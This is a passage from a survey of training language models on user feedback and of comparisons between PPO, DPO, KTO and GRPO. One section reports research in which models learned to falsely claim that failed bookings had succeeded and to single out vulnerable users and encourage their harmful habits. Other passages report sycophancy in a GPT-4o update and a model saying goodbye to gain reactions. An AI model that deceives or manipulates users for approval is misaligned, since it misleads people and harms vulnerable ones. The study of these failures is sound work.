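The bias can also reverse a ranking. Suppose answer B satisfies 700 of its 1,000 readers, and 4% of both satisfied and dissatisfied readers click. B gets 28 thumbs-up and 12 thumbs-down, or 70% approval, so A looks better than B.

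If the developer knows the response probabilities, they can correct for who responds by dividing each count by its response probability, which is a form of importance weighting. For A, 60 / 0.10 = 600 and 10 / 0.025 = 400, so the corrected rate is 600 / 1,000 = 60%, which is the true rate.

These probabilities are hard to know because they depend on satisfaction, which the developer sees only for people who click. Answer A received 60 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, and another 930 readers didn't click. Anywhere from 60 to 990 readers could have been satisfied, because each number fits the records for some pair of click rates among satisfied and dissatisfied readers. Adjusting for country or topic works only if satisfied and dissatisfied readers within each group are equally likely to click. Frauen and colleagues therefore want developers to state whether they are treating missing labels as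 ignorable.

Click rates vary by topic. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the Love reaction, a heart emoji, in Meta's AI chatbot. Users gave it to about 0.1% of messages. The reactions clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat.

### What silence means

Copying an answer and giving it a Love reaction have no negative equivalents. Someone who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it, or may have read it and learned what they needed. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM, a method for learning a reward model from such data.

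For each prompt and response, ImplicitRM estimates the probability p that the user is satisfied and the probability q that the user is inclined to act. The user copies the response only if they are both satisfied and inclined to act, so the chance of a copy is pq. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.5, 30% of users copy the response. Another 30% are satisfied but passive, 20% are dissatisfied and active, and 20% dissatisfied and passive. An uncopied response therefore has a 0.3 / 0.7 = 43% chance of having satisfied the user.

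The method uses this chance as a partial label. Its loss for the reward model is

−Σ [w log p + (1 − w) log(1 − p)],

where w is 1 for a copied response and p(1 − q) / (1 − pq) for an uncopied one. A similar loss trains q. The algorithm alternates between computing the labels from its current estimates and using the labels to update those estimates.

ImplicitRM assumes that copying always indicates satisfaction, so it would wrongly count a user who copies faulty code to test it as satisfied. It also assumes that, for a given prompt and response, a user's satisfaction is independent of their inclination to act. Wang and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the loss is unbiased if the estimated probabilities of the four groups are correct.

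That last condition assumes that most of the problem is already solved, because the records determine only the product pq. A copy rate of 30% fits p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, or p = 1 and q = 0.3. Training also returns whichever pair it starts from. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, an uncopied response gets a label of 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29, and the average label is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.29 = 0.5, which is the starting value of p. The two losses also have the same form, so they don't establish which estimate is satisfaction and which is the inclination to act. Identifying p requires further information, such as a survey of randomly chosen users or a justified restriction on how q varies.

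The researchers tested the method on simulated clicks. They took three datasets with known labels, split the labels into good and bad, and hid some of the good ones. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained.

| Dataset | Treating silence as dissatisfaction | Best alternative | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
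| UltraFeedback (overall score) | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

They also used the safety reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and an AI judge rated its responses to HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests. The judge rated 92.6% of responses as safe with ImplicitRM, 90.6% with the best alternative, and 83.8% when silence counted as dissatisfaction.

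So treating silence as a negative label hurts performance, and ImplicitRM does somewhat better than existing remedies. But in the simulation, the chance that a user acted on a response depended only on its true label, so every good response was equally likely to get a click. The simulation therefore leaves out the case that motivated the method, in which people copy factual answers but rarely copy casual conversation.

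### Learning from single verdicts

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons give the developer both positive and negative labels, but rarely for two responses to the same prompt, so DPO can't use the data directly. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only single responses marked desirable or undesirable.

Let r be log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), and let z₀ be the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, which KTO estimates roughly from each batch. With u = β(r − z₀), the value of a response is

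λ_D σ(u) if it is desirable, and λ_U σ(−u) if it is undesirable.

The loss is the average of λ minus this value, so training raises the probability of desirable responses and lowers that of undesirable ones. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of response counts in the loss, and both are 1 by default.

The formula comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gambles. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, respond less to each further gain or loss, and mind losses more than equal gains. KTO assumes that people value text in a similar way, with z₀ as the reference point and a logistic curve in place of the original one. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that people almost certainly don't judge text according to the curve for gambles.

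KTO's target also differs from an average outcome. Suppose a share m of a response's labels are desirable and both weights are 1. Its average value is

m σ(u) + (1 − m) σ(−u) = (1 − m) + (2m − 1) σ(u),

which increases with u whenever m is above one half. KTO therefore pushes up both a response that 60% of people like and one that 90% like, although it pushes the second four times as hard at the same u. A policy that maximised the average outcome would always write the second. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that KTO resolves contradictory feedback in the majority's favour, which many theories of fairness would reject.

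When clicks are voluntary, the majority of labels may not reflect the majority of readers. Suppose an answer satisfies only 400 of 1,000 people, with the same click rates as answer A. It gets 40 thumbs-up and 15 thumbs-down, so KTO makes it more likely. Setting λ_U to four times λ_D would correct this, but a developer would need to know the click rates to choose that ratio. "KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" recommends setting the weights so that the two kinds of label have roughly equal total influence, which balances the dataset but doesn't correct for who clicked.

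KTO has an advantage over DPO with noisy data because it gives almost no weight to examples whose labels strongly conflict with the policy's implied rewards. A few accidental clicks therefore do little harm, but KTO may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

In one test, the researchers used KTO to train Mistral 7B on the OpenAssistant dataset, keeping only one response per prompt. This removed 72% of the data, yet KTO's win rate was 63%, compared with 60% for DPO on the full set of pairs, a difference within the margin of error. The test shows that KTO can learn without pairs. But the labels came from comparisons, so it doesn't show how well KTO works when users decide whether to give feedback.

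### When a pleased user is badly served

Even if every user responded, their feedback could reward the wrong behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B with KTO on feedback from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the error. Admitting the failure tended to bring bad feedback, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

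In another task, simulated users asked for advice about harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage their habits while giving the rest appropriate advice. The profiles of the 2% described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without that cue. Weighting by response rates can't fix this, because these users' feedback is itself misleading.

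The researchers tried two remedies:

- **Adding safety data** to each round of training had little effect on the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the data.
- **Filtering out harmful conversations** with another language model worked better in some tasks. In the booking task it stopped the lies, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration. These experiments used language models as users, in situations chosen because feedback was likely to be misleading. They show that a model can learn through training to identify and exploit a small group of vulnerable users, but not how often this happens in real products.

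The best-known case from a real product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the company changed several things at once, we can't tell from its account how much the thumbs data contributed.

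OpenAI's tests before release didn't prevent the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no deployment test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because the users had responded well. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

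### Randomised tests of deployed models

Randomly assigning users to models, as in an A/B test, removes confounding from the comparison. But if the test still measures clicks, it shows only which model gets more of them.

Han and colleagues ran such a test with three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They first trained a reward model to predict Love reactions, using no reaction as the negative label. They then combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving it a different weight in each version. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

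| Weight on Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a Love reaction in the training data, because people often react at the end of a conversation. The model with the highest weight learned to say goodbye even when users weren't ending the conversation. Its 28% increase in Love reactions amounts to only about 28 more per 100,000 prompts, because these reactions are so rare. The 9.7% increase is only just statistically significant, and the calculation probably overstates its precision because it treats prompts from the same user as independent.

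Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of responses given a Love reaction was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. This doesn't show that training a model to get more Love reactions will keep users, since people who already like the chatbot may both react more and stay longer.

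A later Meta project relied less on clicks. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for chatting with fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found users' signals noisy even after heavy filtering, so it based the main reward on trained annotators' comparisons. Of the user signals it tried, it ended up using only thumbs-up reactions and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and it used these only to select training examples.

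Week-long randomised tests found that seven of the eight models released after launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which measures how regularly people engaged, and 19.4% in depth, which measures how much people engaged, excluding those who didn't engage at all. The depth results may therefore compare different kinds of users if the model affects who engages.

Results for the eighth model show why developers need such tests. The reward model scored the eighth model's responses higher than its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, well above the usual range, but in only 43.7% on internal ones. With real users, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting the reward model and now aim for a win rate of about 60%.

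Online shops can measure outcomes closer to their goals, such as purchases. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the Chinese shopping site Taobao and updates its policy daily using clicks. In a 30-day randomised test, the system increased attributed orders by 10.3% and the share of users who returned within a week by 3.7%. A chatbot that gives medical or personal advice has no measure of success equivalent to a purchase, and more use may even be a bad sign.

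### What ordinary use can add

The best reason to use this feedback is that it comes from people with real needs. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow researchers' guidelines and may not share users' priorities. A programmer also knows whether a suggested change fixed their bug, which an outside rater might struggle to judge. Because the responses come from the current model, the data also cover its outputs better than an old set of comparisons would.

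Feedback from use can also predict later feedback well. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the Love reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests. The model is therefore useful for forecasting users' reactions before a release, but the correlation doesn't show that those reactions measure quality.

Ordinary feedback can't replace randomised ratings, because collecting more of it doesn't remove the bias from who responds or what pleases them. But developers can use it to fit the outcome model in a doubly robust estimate, which then needs only a smaller random sample for its correction. They could collect that sample in the product by asking randomly chosen users to rate a response and following up with those who don't answer. For advice whose results take time to appear, they would also need to ask later whether it had worked.

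## Which methods do better in experiments?

A fair comparison of two training methods would use the same fine-tuned starting model, preference data, tuning effort and compute for both, and one judge to score all the results. Few experiments meet all these conditions. Compute is especially hard to equalise, because RLHF usually uses much more of it than DPO on the same data.

Unequal tuning can easily decide which method does better. While developing the open model Tülu 3, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tried a version of DPO that divides each response's log-probability by its length. With the same data and starting model, its average benchmark score ranged from 46.8 to 57.3, depending on the learning rate, β and the number of passes through the data. The starting model scored 55.7, so with bad settings the method appeared to make the model worse. Making three passes instead of one,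 with everything else unchanged, lowered the average score by 3.9 points.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) mostly uses the same settings for every method, but the comparison may still be unfair because those settings may suit one method better than another. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2025) compares DPO, its length-normalised version and SimPO, a variant with no reference policy. All three perform about equally well at their best settings, but worse settings affect them very differently.

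### PPO against DPO in 2024

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked why academic benchmarks favoured DPO when ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO. They trained Llama 2 7B with each method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. When GPT-4 compared the two models' answers, PPO won 42% of the time, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties. Iterative DPO, which repeatedly generates new responses and labels them with a reward model, came closer, losing to PPO by 36% to 28%.

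They traced part of DPO's weakness to coverage. On a safety dataset, they started with a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions, whose responses differed from those in the comparisons. PPO then produced safe responses 99.5% of the time, and DPO only 55.4%. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe responses before running DPO raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Also dropping pairs in which both responses were safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%. Two rounds of iterative DPO reached 99.7%, but the answers were much less helpful than PPO's.

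The methods differed most on programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% after fine-tuning and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO, it wrote meaningless snippets and solved none. DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, whereas PPO trained on the model's own programs. PPO's reward came from running test cases, so this experiment doesn't show how PPO performs with a reward model learned from people's choices.

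PPO's success on code also depended on tuning. A model trained using PPO with a small batch solved 18.0% of introductory problems in another programming dataset, compared with 38.6% for the fine-tuned model. Normalising the reward signal, enlarging the batch and slowly updating the reference policy towards the trained one raised PPO's result to 44.4%. On dialogue, the same changes made little difference, and PPO scored higher than DPO even without them.

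Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 with DPO and with PPO on five datasets, using at most 60,908 comparisons from each. PPO's average over 11 benchmarks was 0.7 points higher than DPO's. PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness.

PPO's coding advantage over DPO appeared with all five datasets. Its safety advantage came almost entirely from one, a set of votes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. With the other four, PPO was slightly less safe than DPO on average. One dataset also accounts for much of the loss in truthfulness, so these category averages may not predict results on another dataset.

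Lambert and colleagues found no advantage for PPO over DPO. In an early test with UltraFeedback, DPO scored 55.2 and the better of two PPO runs scored 55.5, while the best length-normalised DPO run scored 57.3. In a later comparison on a larger mixture of data, PPO scored about the same as DPO or slightly lower. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about four hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. The team chose DPO for preference training, but noted that more tuning might have improved PPO.

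These results conflict less than they seem to. Xu and colleagues tested DPO on comparisons far from what the model would write, where theory predicts the most trouble. Lambert and colleagues' preference data for Tülu 3 include responses from their own fine-tuned model, so coverage was probably better. Xu and colleagues also worked hard on tuning PPO, whereas Lambert and colleagues tried many DPO settings and trained their reward model only once. On broad collections of preference data, the two methods usually scored within about a point of each other.

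### Fresh responses and newer algorithms

Comparing PPO with DPO changes both the loss and the source of the responses. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated the two. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on real chatbot prompts and scored the responses with an existing reward model. Offline DPO used only responses that the model had written before training. In online DPO, the model wrote new responses after every update, and in semi-online DPO it did so after every five or ten.

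They also tested GRPO, which writes a group of responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, with an adjustment for length and GPT-4o as the judge, the win rates against a fixed model's answers were:

- 38.3% for offline DPO
- 59.4% and 60.7% for semi-online DPO, with new responses after every ten and every five updates
- 60.1% for online DPO
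- 55.0% for GRPO

The pattern was similar on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers. Offline DPO solved 53.7% of one test set, and every other method solved between 57% and 59%. The source of the responses therefore mattered much more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. The model generating the responses needed only occasional updates, so developers can generate many responses in parallel between them. On chat, though, waiting 100 training steps between these updates made training unstable.

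Changing DPO's formula seems to achieve less. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and 19 other losses for preference data, five times each, on pairs of its own answers to school mathematics problems. None of the 19 was significantly better than DPO after correction for the number of tests. Even the 4.1-point lead of the highest-scoring loss was not significant, so the experiment could have failed to detect useful improvements. In a separate comparison, a version of GRPO reached 58.0% accuracy, against 49.1% for offline DPO.

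Li also reports that rankings reverse with model size. SimPO was the worst of the main preference methods at 1.5 billion parameters but the best at 7 billion, with 85.8% accuracy, compared with 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for supervised fine-tuning. Formatting explains much of its lead over fine-tuning. A more lenient way of extracting answers lowers SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raises fine-tuning's by 3.9, which leaves them less than a point apart. The 7-billion-parameter comparison does not include GRPO.

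Other broad comparisons have not produced a single winner. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma with equal tuning budgets, over 3,500 runs in total. The leaders, which did not include PPO, were IPO, online DPO, GRPO, REINFORCE (a simpler policy-gradient method than PPO) and training the model to imitate the best of several responses.

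Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with online DPO, PPO and GRPO, using the same reward model. GRPO did best overall. Letting the model reason before it answered helped with all three algorithms. With GRPO and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, reasoning first raised the average score on three chat benchmarks from 35.8 to 44.0.

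Developers still use both DPO (as in Olmo 3) and RLHF (as in Nemotron 3 Super) for preference training. Tülu 3's final recipe uses length-normalised DPO and reserves PPO for tasks with checkable answers. In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues called DPO and GRPO the gold standard for fine-tuning.

### Why two stages can beat one

In principle, fitting a reward model first shouldn't help. The reward model can't hold more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to fit it, and using it to score new responses adds no human judgments. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that training a policy directly on the comparisons and training it through a reward model have the same best policies in an idealised setting where the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards.

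They then tested this with Pythia models that summarise Reddit posts. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and used the same comparisons, with one extra layer to produce a score. In the two-stage method, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. Offline DPO used the original comparisons, with the same settings and number of updates. When GPT-4o judged the summaries, the two-stage method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, whether the researchers used all of the comparisons or only part of them.

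Swamy and colleagues considered five existing or plausible explanations and found each insufficient. One is that a model's own responses are inherently more useful for training, but it is unclear what these responses add, because the reward model that labels them learned from the original comparisons.

Coverage is another explanation for the gap, and they accept that it contributes. However, adding a KL penalty to DPO, as HyPO does, doesn't close the whole gap, and SimPO does well on several benchmarks without a reference policy.

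The researchers nearly tripled the number of prompts, and the win rate barely changed. If extra responses made the optimisation easier even without adding new information, more of them should have helped further.

Reward models might also make better use of varied data than policies do. To test this, the researchers replaced the original comparisons with a narrower set, in which the fine-tuned model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. Two-stage training still improved on offline DPO.

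The fifth explanation is that reward models generalise better to new responses than DPO's implicit reward does. They did, but they also predicted held-out choices from the original data more accurately, so better generalisation can't be the whole explanation. Something must also make the reward easier to learn.

Swamy and colleagues propose that the cause is a generation–verification gap, meaning that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can then learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and the second stage only has to find the best policy for that rule. DPO has to search among all policies, including those that would be best only for a very complicated reward. This is close to Shi and colleagues' earlier argument that a policy is harder to represent than a reward, but here the policy and reward models are equally expressive and differ in how much data they need.

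In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one of the same size. They also predicted that the advantage of two stages would disappear if judging became as hard as writing, and tested this in two ways:

- **Two-word summaries** make writing about as simple as judging. Two-stage training improved the win rate by about one point at most.
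- **Scoring by word overlap** makes judging harder. The score, called ROUGE-L, measures how closely a summary matches the wording of one particular human-written summary, so a reward model would have to know that text. Two-stage training brought no improvement, although a second pass of ordinary DPO brought a little.

Both predictions came true, but other explanations fit these results too. A policy that writes only two words can produce far fewer outputs that its data doesn't cover, so the coverage explanation also predicts a smaller gap. When the score was word overlap, the reward model wasn't given the summary that determined the score, and an inaccurate reward model would help little under any theory. The hypothesis also implies that the gap would vanish with enough data, but it didn't shrink as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the dataset still being too small.

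### What the experiments measure

| Study | Model | Training data | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | HH-RLHF | GPT-4's choices | PPO won 42%, DPO 30% |
| Xu and colleagues | Code Llama 34B | CodeContests, scored by tests | Problems solved | PPO 22.4%, DPO 0% |
| Ivison and colleagues | Tülu 2 13B | Five preference datasets | 11 benchmarks | PPO ahead by 0.7 points |
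| Lambert and colleagues | Early Tülu 3 | UltraFeedback | Benchmark average | Length-normalised DPO 57.3, PPO 55.5, DPO 55.2 |
| Swamy and colleagues | Pythia | Reddit summaries | GPT-4o's choices | Online DPO ahead of offline by 10–12 points |
| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma 2B | Reddit summaries and HH-RLHF | Rewards, word overlap and a Gemma 7B judge | Five methods lead, PPO not among them |
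| Lanchantin and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Chat prompts with a reward model | AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4o | Online DPO 60.1%, GRPO 55.0%, offline DPO 38.3% |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B | Chat prompts with a reward model | Seven benchmarks | GRPO best overall |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | School mathematics | Correct answers | GRPO 58.0%, offline DPO 49.1% |

None of these results comes from people judging the trained models' responses. Tests with checkable answers, such as the AuxDPO tests, avoid a judge's biases but measure only correctness.

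Language models used as judges may give higher scores to the same features as the reward model used in training, such as length or confident wording. A method that exploits the reward model more thoroughly will then look better than it is. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, written by one of Ivison's co-authors, describes their PPO models as "extremely yappy and a little unhinged" despite high scores on the length-adjusted AlpacaEval. Swamy and colleagues partly addressed this concern by also calculating the training objective, without GPT-4o, and online training still did better.

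The ranking of closely matched models can also depend on the judge. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, Lanchantin and colleagues' online DPO model beat their GRPO model by 62.8 to 59.1 when an older version of GPT-4 was the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, GRPO led by 54.3 to 50.4. Offline DPO scored far lower with both judges, so that result is more secure than the ranking of the top two.

An inaccurate judge also makes differences between methods harder to detect. Spangher and colleagues estimate that their judge was right about 70% of the time. If its errors were random, a method that truly won 60% of comparisons would appear to win 54%. They used 200 prompts per method, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so this result would be hard to distinguish from no improvement.

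Training that improves a model on one measure can also make it worse on another. After Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model with online DPO on chat prompts alone, it solved 35.0% of the problems in a mathematics test, down from 47.4% before training.

The choice of dataset often matters more than the choice between PPO and DPO. When Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 datasets, average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, a spread of 9.5 points, compared with the 0.7-point difference between the algorithms. The lowest score came from training on human votes from Chatbot Arena, which improved instruction following by 6.5 points but lowered safety from 91.8 to 58.1. That dataset's rank therefore depends heavily on how much weight safety gets in the average.

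In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) held DPO's settings fixed and changed only the dataset. Average scores across five datasets differed by 3.8 points for a Llama model and 2.5 for a Qwen model. In four of the datasets, scores from a separate reward model, FsfairX, matched only 70–80% of the recorded choices. Some of the mismatched choices may be mistakes, but FsfairX is also biased towards elaborate answers, as its results on RM-Bench showed. Djuhera and colleagues combined FsfairX's scores with ratings of prompt quality to select a mixture that was 30% smaller than the best single dataset but gave better results on key benchmarks.

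There is much less evidence about the causal methods. The experiments described earlier didn't test CPO against well-tuned RLHF or DPO, or DRPO against well-tuned DPO. Most tests of confounding measure a reward model's accuracy without training a policy on it. None of the studies in the table deliberately changes the mix of people between training and testing, although causal adjustment should help most when that mix changes.

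A direct test could use the earlier example of doctors and patients. Researchers would collect choices mainly from doctors on specialist questions, then train models with RLHF, DPO and a causal method, using equal tuning budgets. Randomly chosen patients would then compare the models' answers without knowing which method had produced them.
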